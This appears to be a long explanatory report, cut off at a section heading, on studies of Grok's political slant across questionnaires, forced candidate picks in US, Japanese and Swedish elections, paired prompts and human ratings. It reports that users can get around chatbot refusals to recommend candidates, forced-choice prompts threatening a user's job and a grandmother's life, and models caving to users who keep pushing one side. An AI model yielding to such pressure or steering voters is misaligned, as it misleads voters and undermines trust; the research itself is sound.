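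Early versions of Grok leaned left on questionnaires like this. Maxim Lott's website Tracking AI gives chatbots the Political Compass test and keeps updating the results. When Google's chatbot was still called Bard (before February 2024), The National Pulse's *AI Political Bias Tracker Reveals All Major Models Are Economically and Socially Leftist* reported that all the major models on the site, including Grok, were left of centre on both axes. AllSides' *A.I. IS left-wing and biased against conservatives, study confirms* (2024) reported that a study of 24 models, including Grok, got largely progressive answers on several tests of values and party affiliation.

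The New York Times put the same ideology survey questions to Grok over time. FlowingData reported that by 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, particularly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, so a single average would have hidden most of the movement.

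### Promptfoo's test of Grok 4

Promptfoo, which sells tools for testing language models, ran a much larger test in July 2025. *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* is partly a demonstration of those tools. The company wrote a few political statements, used its software to expand the set to 2,500, and sent them to four models through their APIs. Each model had to agree or disagree in one sentence, without hedging or claiming neutrality. An LLM judge then rated each reply on a seven-point scale from 1 (strongly left-wing) to 0 (strongly right-wing), with 0.5 as the centre.

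| Model | Average score | Strongly left or strongly right | Centrist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.745 | 30.8% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.718 | 57.8% | 5.5% |
| Grok 4 | 0.655 | 67.9% | 2.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.646 | 38.7% | 16.1% |

All four averages are left of centre, with Grok and Claude the closest to it. The 0.009 gap between those two is meaningless, because when Promptfoo had all four models judge every reply, Grok's average ranged from 0.628 with Claude as judge to 0.685 with GPT-4.1 as judge, a spread about six times the gap. Promptfoo reports no human check of the scores, and its write-up names three different OpenAI models as the original judge in different places.

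The share of strong answers is more interesting than the average. Grok 4 strongly agreed that corporate taxes should fall and also that companies should share their profits with workers. One answer scored 0 and the other 1, so their average is that of a perfect centrist. Some of this could come from a tendency to agree with any statement, but Grok also flatly opposed government ownership of utilities, which GPT-4.1 and Gemini supported. The ban on hedging presumably pushed all the models towards strong answers, but Claude had the same instruction and gave far fewer of them. Grok 4 does seem to have been blunter than its rivals, and this test supports that part of xAI's advertising best.

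Promptfoo also announced that Grok was harsher on Musk's companies than any other model. It cites the fall in Grok's average score from 0.655 overall to 0.514 on questions about Musk and his companies, which was the largest drop among the four models and was found by all four judges. But the scale measures political lean rather than criticism. Lower scores mean more right-wing answers, which are often friendlier to large companies. For example, a model that disagreed with a statement calling for tighter regulation of Tesla would get a lower score while taking Tesla's side. Promptfoo's figures may therefore show the opposite of what it concluded. Checking this would require rating whether each answer favours the company.

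### Nearly 500 American races

Asking a chatbot to choose a candidate is closer to how people use chatbots than giving it a questionnaire. *AI Roundtable Poll*, a demonstration by Opper, another software vendor, made five models vote for a party. Grok 4.1 Fast voted Republican and the other four voted Democratic. The poll recorded only one answer per model, so it proves very little. However, a far bigger study found the same split in October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections.

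Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol who to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and state governor. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, the researchers asked about each race through the API and added, "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." Both models could search the web. Grok named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT named the Democrat in 97%. The two models agreed on a candidate in fewer than 10% of races.

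These leans are very large. A model that picked the likely winners would have split fairly evenly between the parties, because the races included safe seats for both. Even if one party did have the better candidate almost everywhere, at most one of the two models could be right. Grok's choices did not depend only on party, however. Parikh said it was more likely to name the Democrat where the Republican faced a serious controversy, such as allegations of sexual harassment.

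The models also read different things before answering.

| | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Sources it often cited | X (41% of answers), a Christian conservative voter guide (39%), the website of the conservative campaign group Turning Point Action (23%), nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia | Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios, Reddit |
| Issues it searched for more | Immigration, taxes, crime, energy | Healthcare, abortion |
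| Candidates it searched for | More often both | More often the Democrat, sometimes without the Republican |

Grok was the more balanced of the two models in which candidates it looked up, but it still chose Republicans. The voter guide may help explain this. A page that rates or endorses candidates is more useful than a newspaper profile to a model that must name one, so requiring a single name could itself steer the search towards partisan pages.

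The sources Grok uses seem to vary with the question. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models searched for and cited when voters asked about the 2026 Senate races, and reported that Grok relied especially heavily on the New York Times. Most of Convovo's races must have been for the House, since the Senate and the governorships together had only about 70 seats up for election. Newspapers write far less about an ordinary House race, which leaves more room for voter guides and X posts.

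In November 2025, a writer for the conservative site PJ Media (2025) showed Grok sample ballots and complained that it recommended voting Democratic, the opposite of Convovo's result. One person's conversation is much weaker evidence than 500 races, but it involved an earlier model. Grok 4.7 has a new base model, so the lean Convovo found may be quite recent.

The consumer versions of Grok and ChatGPT both declined to recommend anyone when Convovo asked them the same direct question. OpenAI objected that the study therefore didn't reflect people's experience of ChatGPT. Parikh answered that users can get around the apps' refusals, and that the recommendations then largely matched the earlier ones. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats* reports that xAI did not comment before the deadline.

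OpenAI has a point, but answers from the API and the app do not always differ much. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported that Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that tested chatbots on questions about voting, compared Claude's answers through the API with those on its website and found them similar. Nobody has published the same comparison for Grok's answers to political questions.

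Grok sometimes chooses a candidate in ordinary conversation too. In October 2026, Yale researchers had about 2,500 people in 35 states use ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini as they normally would to learn about their Senate race. More than a third asked for help choosing a candidate. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* reported that when people asked for a choice without describing their own views, Grok was the only model to choose a candidate with any regularity, in 14% of those conversations. Once people had described their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, with Grok and Gemini in between. The researchers didn't measure which party the recommendations favoured, so it is unknown whether Grok's choices in that 14% of conversations resembled Convovo's 92%.

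### Thirty races without web search

TechCrunch, which reported on the Convovo study, asked Parikh to repeat part of it with web search turned off. He used 30 races and gave the models the candidates' names.

| | Named the Democrat | Named the Republican | Named nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24 | 1 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3 | 0 | 27 |

Without search, GPT still picked the Democrat in 24 of the 25 races where it made a choice (96%, compared with 97% with search), but Grok no longer favored Republicans. Parikh concluded that GPT's choices came mostly from its training, while Grok's came from its search terms and the pages it found.

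This is probably the most useful result in the study, and it makes it less likely that xAI trained Grok to prefer Republicans in the way that GPT apparently prefers Democrats. If xAI had, one would expect Grok to name at least a few Republicans from memory. If Grok still had a 92% chance of picking the Republican whenever it chose, it would pick three Democrats in a row about once in 2,000 tries.

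But three choices is a very small sample. A model with no lean that chose by coin flip would name three Democrats one time in eight. The three races may also be unusual, for example if Grok had learned in training about a scandal involving the Republican. And the 27 refusals don't show which way Grok would have gone if it had answered. They might reflect neutrality or ignorance. Many House candidates are obscure, and a model whose training ended before the campaign may never have seen their names. In that case, declining is sensible, and GPT's readiness to choose anyway looks worse.

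Parikh's team also could neither see nor remove some of the text in its requests. Every API request to Grok contained about 1,240 extra tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads), or roughly 900 English words, according to UA.News. This text might just describe Grok's tools, or it might contain political instructions, such as an order to stay non-partisan unless the evidence favours one side. Such an order would make Grok refuse to choose when it had no web pages and choose when it had some, so the experiment would be measuring the effect of that order.

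Even if the hidden text is harmless, the model's influence is hard to separate from that of its searches, because Grok writes its own search terms. If it looks up the candidates' positions on immigration, taxes and crime, it has already selected the issues on which to compare them. That selection could come from training. A tendency to trust a Christian voter guide could also come from training, or equally from the way xAI's search tool ranks pages. Turning off search removes all of these influences at once.

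In a better experiment, the tester would save the pages that Grok and GPT found for each race, then give each model the other's pages with live search off. If the choices changed with the pages, the lean would come from what the models find. If Grok still chose Republicans after reading GPT's pages, the lean would come from Grok or its instructions. Running this several times on every race would cost more than the 30 questions did, but it isn't difficult.

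### The Japanese election

An experiment in Japan comes closer to isolating the effect of search, because it ran the same Grok model with two sets of sources. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, tested five model configurations in the week before the Lower House election of 8 February 2026. They focused on the part of the election in which people vote for one of eleven parties rather than for a person.

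The prompts, all in Japanese, came from invented voters. Each voter was a man or a woman, lived in a city or the countryside, and came from one of 11 regions. A voter either gave no political opinion or gave a left-leaning or right-leaning one on one of 12 issues, which makes 25 possibilities. These combinations gave 1,100 prompts per model per day and 36,300 in the whole experiment. The prompt told the model to search for current information, name one party on the first line and then explain the choice. The experiment tested Grok 4.1 Fast through the API in two forms, one that searched only the web and one that also searched X.

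| Grok 4.1 Fast | Web only | Web and X |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the Liberal Democratic Party, voter gave no opinion | 49.8% | 40.7% |
| Chose the Communist Party, voter gave no opinion | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Refused, all prompts | 0% | 0% |
| Site it cited most | The newspaper Nikkei | X |

The Liberal Democratic Party is the conservative party that has governed Japan for most of its postwar history. Grok picked it about half the time when the voter gave no opinion, and so did OpenAI's older GPT-4o Mini. The experiment can't show whether the models lean right or just picked the biggest party.

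Adding one sentence about the voter's opinion affected the models' choices far more than changing the voter's gender. When the voter opposed amending the constitution, the version of Grok with X search became 98 percentage points more likely to choose the Communist Party, which it had never chosen for voters without a stated opinion. Changing the voter's gender shifted the models' support for the Liberal Democrats by at most 7 points. All five configurations converged on the Communists when voters gave left-leaning opinions, even though other left-wing parties held the same position on the constitution. In March 2026 the researchers found the same pattern in newer models, including Grok 4.20.

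Miyazaki and Hall trace the convergence to which sources the models could access. The Communist Party keeps its website and newspaper open to everyone, while large Japanese news organisations block AI companies' web crawlers. This explanation may well be true for GPT-5 Mini, which cited party websites more than any other kind of source in 42% of its answers, but it fits Grok less well. Both forms of Grok relied mostly on national newspapers, yet the largest swings to the Communists came from Grok. The researchers say that the citations don't explain the differences between models.

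The comparison between the two forms of Grok is cleaner, because only the search changed. Over all the prompts, the Liberal Democrats lost 1.4 points and the Communists lost 1.0 when X was added. Reiwa, a small party of the radical left, gained the most, at 1.9 points. On balance this is a slight move to the left. X therefore doesn't push Grok to the right everywhere, and the researchers suggest that Japanese politicians of all kinds use X. The effect of adding X is also tiny compared with that of the voter's opinion.

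Convovo's question included no opinions, so its 92% figure applies to a voter Grok 4.7 knows nothing about. If that model responds to opinions as Grok 4.1 Fast did in Japan, it might well choose a Democrat for an American who mentioned supporting abortion rights. The Japanese voters were also artificial. The researchers wrote their opinions, and each voter asked one question with no follow-up.

### Whether a forced answer is an opinion

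Röttger and colleagues raised the main objection to all these tests in early 2024. If a model picks a side only when forced, its choice may not reveal much about how it treats its users. They gave the Political Compass test to ten models, none of them Grok, at first without requiring them to choose. Three of the four GPT models never gave a usable answer, and the most compliant model gave one about three-quarters of the time. The researchers read 100 of the unusable replies. In 95 of them the model said it couldn't express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides.

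The results also depended on how the prompt forced a choice. Some prompts told the model to pick an option, while another warned that the user would lose a job, and a grandmother would die, if it didn't. Meta's Llama 2 models picked an option when the prompt simply told them to, but did not when it added the threats. Small changes in wording also changed the results. GPT-3.5's position shifted by about three points on the Compass when the question asked it to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the proposition, which is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart. On 23 of the 62 propositions, it agreed under one wording and disagreed under another.

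Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the way people use them, and claiming no more than the test covers. The exact positions they measured were unreliable, but both of the models they checked stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the Compass in all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Compass on similar grounds: its fixed format allows consistent comparison of many models, and earlier work found that a model tends to lean the same way on different questionnaires.

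Forced votes are also less artificial than forced opinions about authority or free markets, because some people do ask chatbots for help with voting. A Pew survey found that 8% of American adults had used chatbots for election information, and that 40% of those, or about 3% of adults, wanted help choosing how to vote. Most of them probably don't forbid the chatbot to waffle, however.

In reply to the objection, Parikh also argues that a preference which shows up in a forced choice will affect softer questions, such as which issues matter in a race or which candidate is strong on them. There is some evidence of this for ChatGPT. Princeton researchers had 160 people put election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts just before the midterms, and Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reported an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to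 requests for voting advice. The researchers repeated the study a week after the vote, asking whom the person should have chosen. ChatGPT then named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, usually a Democrat, according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026). So ChatGPT rarely chose a candidate in the app, but when it did, it mostly chose from the party that GPT-6.1 Sol chose when forced.

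Grok's forced and unforced results don't match in this way. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reported that the Washington Post found Grok's free-text arguments leaned left more often than not. Vetto, a company that tests models, had a simulated user hold 54 long conversations about elections with each of five models, three times over, and a panel of four models judged whether the replies stayed neutral. Grok 4.3 did best, passing 72% of the time, against 57% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 34% for GPT-5.5. It yielded less than its rivals to a user who kept pushing for one side, which is hard to reconcile with a model that favours Republicans at every opportunity. But Convovo tested a later Grok, so either the format or the model could explain the difference. Testing Grok 4.7 on Vetto's conversations, or Grok 4.3 on Convovo's question, would show which.

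## Political slant in Grok's free-text answers

Researchers can measure political slant in a chatbot's written answers by checking which side's arguments appear, whether people on both sides get equally good help, or how ordinary voters perceive the text. Grok does well on some of these measures and badly on others. Changes in the model can't explain all of the disagreement, because several studies from 2026 tested the same version, Grok 4.3.

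For *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chatbots, and most of the chatbots came out left of centre on most of the tests. Grok was one of them, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left*. Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) combined questionnaires with three measures of free text.

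The models wrote thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures. Rozado counted two-word phrases that one party uses in Congress far more than the other, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "balanced budget" for Republicans. An LLM judge labelled the recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and rated the tone of the comments on 290 politicians, judges and journalists. Grok Beta, an early model, was the second least biased of 20 chatbots on the average of all four measures, though it still leaned left. The phrase count may exaggerate that lean. Rozado points out that "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English than "fiscal year", so a chatbot that writes plainly could score as closer to the Democrats.

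### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six models political questions written by researchers and requested 30-word answers. It used the companies' APIs without personalization, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* A reporter read each answer and noted whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the percentages. The last column here is the left-only percentage minus the right-only percentage.

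| Model | Left only | Right only | Both | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% | 77 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% | 63 points |
| Arya, from the right-wing social network Gab | 50% | 3% | 47% | 47 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% | 43 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% | 7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% | 7 points |

Journalists have described Grok's results in three ways. The Post wrote that even Grok cited left-leaning arguments more often. The Decoder noted that Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model. Mediaite called Grok and Gemini "by far the most balanced". All three descriptions fit the numbers, though Mediaite's is true of Grok only on average.

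Grok and Gemini had the same net lean, 7 points to the left, but Gemini nearly always gave both sides, while Grok gave only one side in 73% of its answers. Grok's left-wing and right-wing answers nearly cancelled out in the average. Someone who asks Grok a single question will probably get one side's case, and which side depends on the question.

The test was also small. GPT-5.5's one right-only answer made up 3% of its answers, which implies about 30 questions, and every percentage in the table fits that number. On that count, Grok gave 12 left-only answers, 10 right-only answers and 8 with both. If Grok were equally likely to favour either side whenever it gave only one, a gap of at least two answers would appear 83% of the time. The Post's data therefore don't show that Grok leans left overall, though it does differ from its rivals, none of which gave more than two right-only answers.

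One of Grok's ten right-only answers was on trans rights. It matched Musk's public views, and The Decoder took this as a sign that someone had deliberately intervened in the model's output on certain topics. That is possible, but the match is weak evidence. Musk has taken conservative positions on much of American politics, so several of the ten answers would probably match his views even without intervention.

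Giving both sides isn't always the better answer. When the chatbots were asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini gave an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy. The Decoder objects that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus. A chatbot that gave only the left-leaning position on those topics might be accurate even if it looked slanted in the Post's table.

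### Matching requests from opposite sides

Anthropic measures even-handedness with pairs of prompts on the same topic from opposite political sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. The tester compares the two replies. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score, whichever side it favours.

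Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The tasks included persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether both replies in a pair were equally helpful, with similar depth and evidence. Grok 4 scored 96%, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 95% and 94% for the two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Grok almost never refused a request, while the Claude models refused 3% and 5%. Grok mentioned opposing views in 34% of its replies, compared with 46% for Claude Opus 4.1.

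Anthropic, a competitor, designed this test and supplied the judge, but that is little reason to doubt Grok's 96%, since one would expect any bias to favour Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to have the traits that the test rewards, which probably helps Claude's scores. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the pairs, and it agreed with the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 92% of them. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another only 85% of the time. The two AI graders differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

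The set-up may have given Grok a slight advantage over GPT-5 and Gemini. Anthropic ran Grok 4 with its published system prompt but ran the other two models without one, and found that system prompts can noticeably change even-handedness.

A high score on paired prompts doesn't rule out a political lean. Grok could help both sides equally and still name the Republican in most races. In Convovo's study, a later version named the Republican in 92% of races.

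Grok 4's average bias of 0.36 in xAI's own paired test looks much worse than its result in Anthropic's test, but xAI's pairs asked it to judge the two sides, while many of Anthropic's asked for help with writing. Grok 4 may have helped both sides equally well with writing but treated them less equally when asked which side was worse.

For the newer Grok 4.3, the closest equivalent is Vetto's test with long election conversations, in which Grok came first. The company also published pass rates for each behaviour that the judges checked:

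| Behaviour | Grok 4.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives each policy option similar detail | 90% | 96% | 87% | 85% |
| Gives no political opinion of its own | 71% | 25% | 7% | 15% |
| Holds the same position at the end as at the start | 61% | 32% | 6% | 4% |
| Declines to take a side when pressed | 59% | 19% | 4% | 3% |

The first row is most similar to Anthropic's measure, and the models' scores on it are close, with Grok slightly behind Claude. Grok's advantage comes from the other three rows, which measure whether a model gives in to a user who keeps arguing. Gemini did best in Anthropic's test and gave both sides most often in the Post's, but it came last here. It apparently starts out balanced and then agrees with any user who keeps arguing.

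Grok was better at resisting economically left-wing users, passing 80% of the checks with them and 66% with economically right-wing users. Vetto sees this as a sign of a conservative economic lean, since a model may be worse at detecting drift in the direction it already leans. The company also warns that the users' topics differed, and some may be harder to stay neutral on.

### The "right-leaning" label

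*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used role-play to put eight models through 20 political scenarios, each with four stages that add pressure to commit. In one scenario, the police install AI cameras to stop muggings. A privacy group then asks the model's character to sue. Next, crime falls, but the character gets a warning for a minor offence. Finally, the system wrongly flags the character as a suspect. At every stage, the model writes what it is thinking and feeling, then what it will do.

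Three LLM judges rated the answers from 0 to 20 on ten traits, five counted as left-wing and five as right-wing. To get a model's score, the researchers subtract 10 from each rating, multiply the result by the trait's weight and add up the ten numbers. Scores can run from −100 (right) to +100 (left).

Grok 4.1 averaged −7.81 over the 20 scenarios, with a standard deviation of 30.83. The standard error is 30.83/√20, or about 6.9, which puts the average 1.13 standard errors from zero. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −22 to +7, so Grok 4.1 might lean clearly to the right or slightly to the left. A model with no lean on this scale would average at least this far from zero in about 27% of such tests (p = 0.27).

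An earlier version of the abstract said more definitely that seven of the models leaned left, "while Grok leaned right". The paper also gives averages of −22.7 and −17.84 for Grok, which make its lean look much clearer than −7.81 does. Other researchers have since repeated the label without the uncertainty. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of the two encyclopedias, cites evaluations that identify Grok as "the only right-leaning model among eight prominent LLMs". The audit uses this to help justify choosing Grok as one of its judges, although it also calls the evidence on Grok mixed.

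The −17.84 comes from a table of average ratings, so readers can work out how much each trait contributed. Negative numbers move the score toward the political right.

| Trait | Counts as | Grok 4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral certainty | Right | −7.9 | 0.0 |
| Individual responsibility | Right | −6.4 | −2.8 |
| Tradition | Right | −2.7 | +1.4 |
| Risk aversion | Right | +0.6 | −2.3 |
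| Deference to authority | Right | +5.0 | +2.3 |
| Openness to difference | Left | −2.9 | +6.3 |
| Egalitarianism | Left | −2.8 | +6.6 |
| Collective responsibility | Left | −1.5 | +4.9 |
| Nuanced pragmatism | Left | +0.1 | +6.8 |
| Progress | Left | +0.8 | +4.4 |
| Total (before rounding) | | −17.84 | +27.59 |

Moral certainty moves Grok's score furthest to the right. This trait measures how definite a model's moral judgments are, so a socialist with firm moral views would also score further right on it. Nuanced pragmatism counts as left-wing. These traits describe the style of a model's answers more than the positions in them, so the test counts some bluntness as conservatism. The two traits together account for almost a third of the 45-point gap between Grok and Claude.

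Grok's and Claude's positions were much closer than their scores. They took the same side in four of the five scenarios for which Khetan and Khetan summarise their stances. Both opposed a $25 minimum wage, a halfway house in the neighbourhood and lessons on gender theory in elementary school, and both supported letting speakers with extreme views give a talk. They differed only on a carbon tax, which Grok opposed and Claude supported with conditions.

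Some of Grok's answers even score as left-wing. In the camera scenario it played a privacy absolutist, cited the philosophers John Locke and John Stuart Mill, and threatened a class action. Claude, acting as judge, rated Grok's deference to authority very low, which counts towards the left. Claude's ratings for the whole scenario come to about +18 by the paper's formula. Libertarian views, such as distrust of both police surveillance and carbon taxes, don't fit well on a single left-right scale, which may be one reason Grok's standard deviation is so large.

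The judges also rated a deliberately balanced answer as a control, and it scored +15.5, which suggests that zero isn't the scale's neutral point. Measured from +15.5, Grok's −7.81 is 23 points to the right, more than three standard errors. The other seven models average between +14 and +28 in the table that gives Grok −17.84, so they would be fairly close to balanced. The control strengthens the case that Grok leans right and weakens the claim that the others lean left. But a balanced answer presumably earns points for nuance and lack of moral certainty, so part of Grok's distance from it is again a matter of style.

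The three judges agreed closely, but they still put the balanced answer on the left. LLM judges can agree because they share a bias, or because the same scoring rules mislead all of them. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found signs of a shared bias in how models classify news articles. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they correctly identified far-left content 19.2% of the time and far-right content only 2.0%. A judge that makes these errors would make a balanced chatbot look left-wing and might miss a chatbot's move far to the right.

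### Writing tasks in the Swedish election

A single score can hide large differences between issues. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences before Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 97 propositions from popular online quizzes that match voters with parties, and 10 of their own, with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, opinion pieces and social media captions. Each combination had a neutral version, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea. They sent the resulting 24,717 Swedish prompts to each of six models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to different companies' APIs.

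An LLM judge sorted the answers into five classes, from only in favour (+2) to only against (−2), and the researchers averaged these numbers for each proposition. For example, Grok 4.3 wrote 77 texts in response to the neutral prompts about introducing a third legal gender. Eleven were only in favour, 1 was mostly in favour, 25 were balanced, 17 were mostly against and 20 were only against. The researchers left out the other 3, which were refusals. Grok's average position was therefore (22 + 1 − 17 − 40)/74, or −0.46. Two people who asked Grok for different kinds of text could have received wholly opposite arguments, even though this average suggests only mild opposition.

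Grok's positions across the 107 propositions had an average correlation of 0.63 with those of the other models. The equivalent figures for the other five were between 0.77 and 0.82. Grok stood out most on migration, crime and gender:

| Proposition | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Require health and education staff to report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Allow deportation of dual citizens | +1.55 | +0.68 |
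| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
| Permit life sentences for teenagers | +1.07 | +0.36 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |

In the last two rows, the other five models on average supported both a third legal gender and the repeal of the existing gender law. This odd combination probably arose because the prompts encouraged agreement. The researchers' example of a neutral prompt is a request for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", and no model argued against any proposition in a majority of its neutral-prompt answers. Grok supported the repeal but opposed the third gender, so a tendency to agree can't explain its answers on gender. This makes it more likely that the Post's finding on trans rights reflects a consistent position, whatever caused it.

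Grok's Swedish texts were often one-sided too. On 50 of the 107 propositions, at least half of its texts gave only the case in favour, compared with 21 for Claude and 2 for GPT. GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 propositions, compared with 9 for Grok.

Grok was almost equally far from the centre-left Social Democrats and the centre-right Moderates, the prime minister's party. Of the six models, it was the furthest from the Left Party and the nearest to the nationalist Sweden Democrats, but Bruinsma and colleagues found that no model was significantly closer to one party than to another after correcting for the number of comparisons. These results therefore don't show that Grok supports the Swedish right. The researchers published before finishing a planned human check of 540 of the judge's labels, so the exact values may change.

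### How the prompt changes the measured stance

The Swedish study built its prompts by inserting a proposition into a template. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) tested whether this method affects the result, using Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.4 mini. On immigration, climate change, AI policy and three wars, Chalkidis compared templated prompts with more natural ones that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote after seeing examples of real users' requests. Three other models judged the answers on the same scale from −2 to +2, but the ends now stood for opposing sides of each topic.

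Grok's average position was 0.36 away from the midpoint with neutral prompts from templates but only 0.05 away with natural neutral prompts, so it looked about seven times as slanted with the templates. GPT 5.4 mini showed a similar difference, at 0.48 with templates and 0.07 with natural prompts.

The phrase inserted into the template seems to be the cause. "What is your take on the climate change and the appropriate policy response?" implies that climate change calls for a policy response, although the question is meant to be neutral. The models tended to answer as if the user had already said that the problem was serious. When asked for information about climate change, Grok gave answers that were 1.25 points further towards urgent action with the templates than with the natural prompts. Three human raters also ranked a template as the most believable prompt less often than either a real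 prompt or one written by Claude.

Grok's absolute positions in the Swedish study are therefore probably too strong. The comparison with other models is more reliable, because all six received the same prompts. But even Grok's relative position on immigration may depend on the study's design. With natural prompts in English, Grok moved 0.52 points towards users who asked for information from a pro-immigration point of view and only 0.07 towards those who wanted less immigration, the opposite of what the Swedish results would have suggested.

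When users shared an opinion on immigration and asked for Grok's view, its answers shifted by at most 0.24 points, whichever side the users were on. GPT 5.4 mini's answers shifted by more than 0.8 points towards users who favoured immigration and not at all towards users who opposed it. On this topic, at least, Grok was less swayed by users' opinions and treated the two sides more equally.

### What American readers perceived

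Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall used human judges instead of language models. They collected answers to 30 political questions from 24 models made by eight companies and showed the answers to 10,007 Americans without naming the models. Participants compared two answers at a time and judged their slant, making 180,126 evaluations in total, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views.

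xAI's models did badly. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reported that participants from both parties saw them as the second most left-leaning, after OpenAI's. They saw Google's and DeepSeek's models as close to neutral.

The survey's results seem to conflict with the Post's, in which Grok tied for the smallest net lean and DeepSeek had one of the largest, but changes to the models may explain the difference. The survey results came out in May 2025, and DeepSeek has released new models since then. In the New York Times' test, xAI's July 2025 updates moved many of Grok's answers to the right. The survey also combined all of a company's models into one result, so its results don't show how any particular version of Grok did.

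Hall acknowledges that human judges can see a factually wrong answer as neutral or a correct one as slanted. This matters less here than it would for a question about crime statistics, because most of the questions involved values, such as whether to keep the death penalty. People also saw less slant when the models were instructed to be neutral, and those answers used words like "complex" and "balance" more often. Participants may partly have been rewarding hedging, which would make a chatbot built to give straight answers tend to look slanted.

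### Why these designs place Grok differently

The tests of Grok 4.3 differ first in the tasks they gave it. The Post's word limit encouraged it to pick a side. Chalkidis's natural prompts let it explain a subject at length, and those answers were nearly neutral. Vetto rewarded holding a position under pressure, which Grok does better than its rivals. A user may see any of these behaviours, depending on how they ask.

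Researchers also differ in what they compare Grok with. If most chatbots lean left, as the Post's results suggest, a model can be to the right of them without being to the right of the public. In Sweden, Grok was more conservative than the other five models on several issues but was still midway between the two largest traditional parties.

Grok's politics vary by subject, so its average depends on how many questions a tester asks about each one. It took conservative positions on gender in both the Post's test and the Swedish study, but Chalkidis found that it leaned towards urgent action on climate change, much as GPT did. The Post counted 12 left-only answers and 10 right-only ones, so replacing two of the questions that Grok answered from the left with two more about trans rights could have reversed the result.

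## Political slant in Grokipedia, the encyclopedia Grok writes

The wording of a tester's question can change how slanted a chatbot looks. Grokipedia avoids this problem because xAI published its articles for ordinary readers, not in response to testers' questions. Many articles also have a Wikipedia counterpart, so researchers can compare how the two encyclopedias describe the same person.

According to Fortune (2025), Musk promoted Grokipedia as less biased than Wikipedia and said its developers had worked to "purge out the propaganda".

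The date of a study matters as much for Grokipedia as the model version does for the chatbot, because the site's articles have changed unevenly over time. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, report that the site launched with about 885,000 articles and had over 6 million by August 2026. They found what seems to be a mass rewrite on 14 March, and no article that changed after 24 April. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, reports that updates resumed only in late September.

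### Members of government in 145 countries

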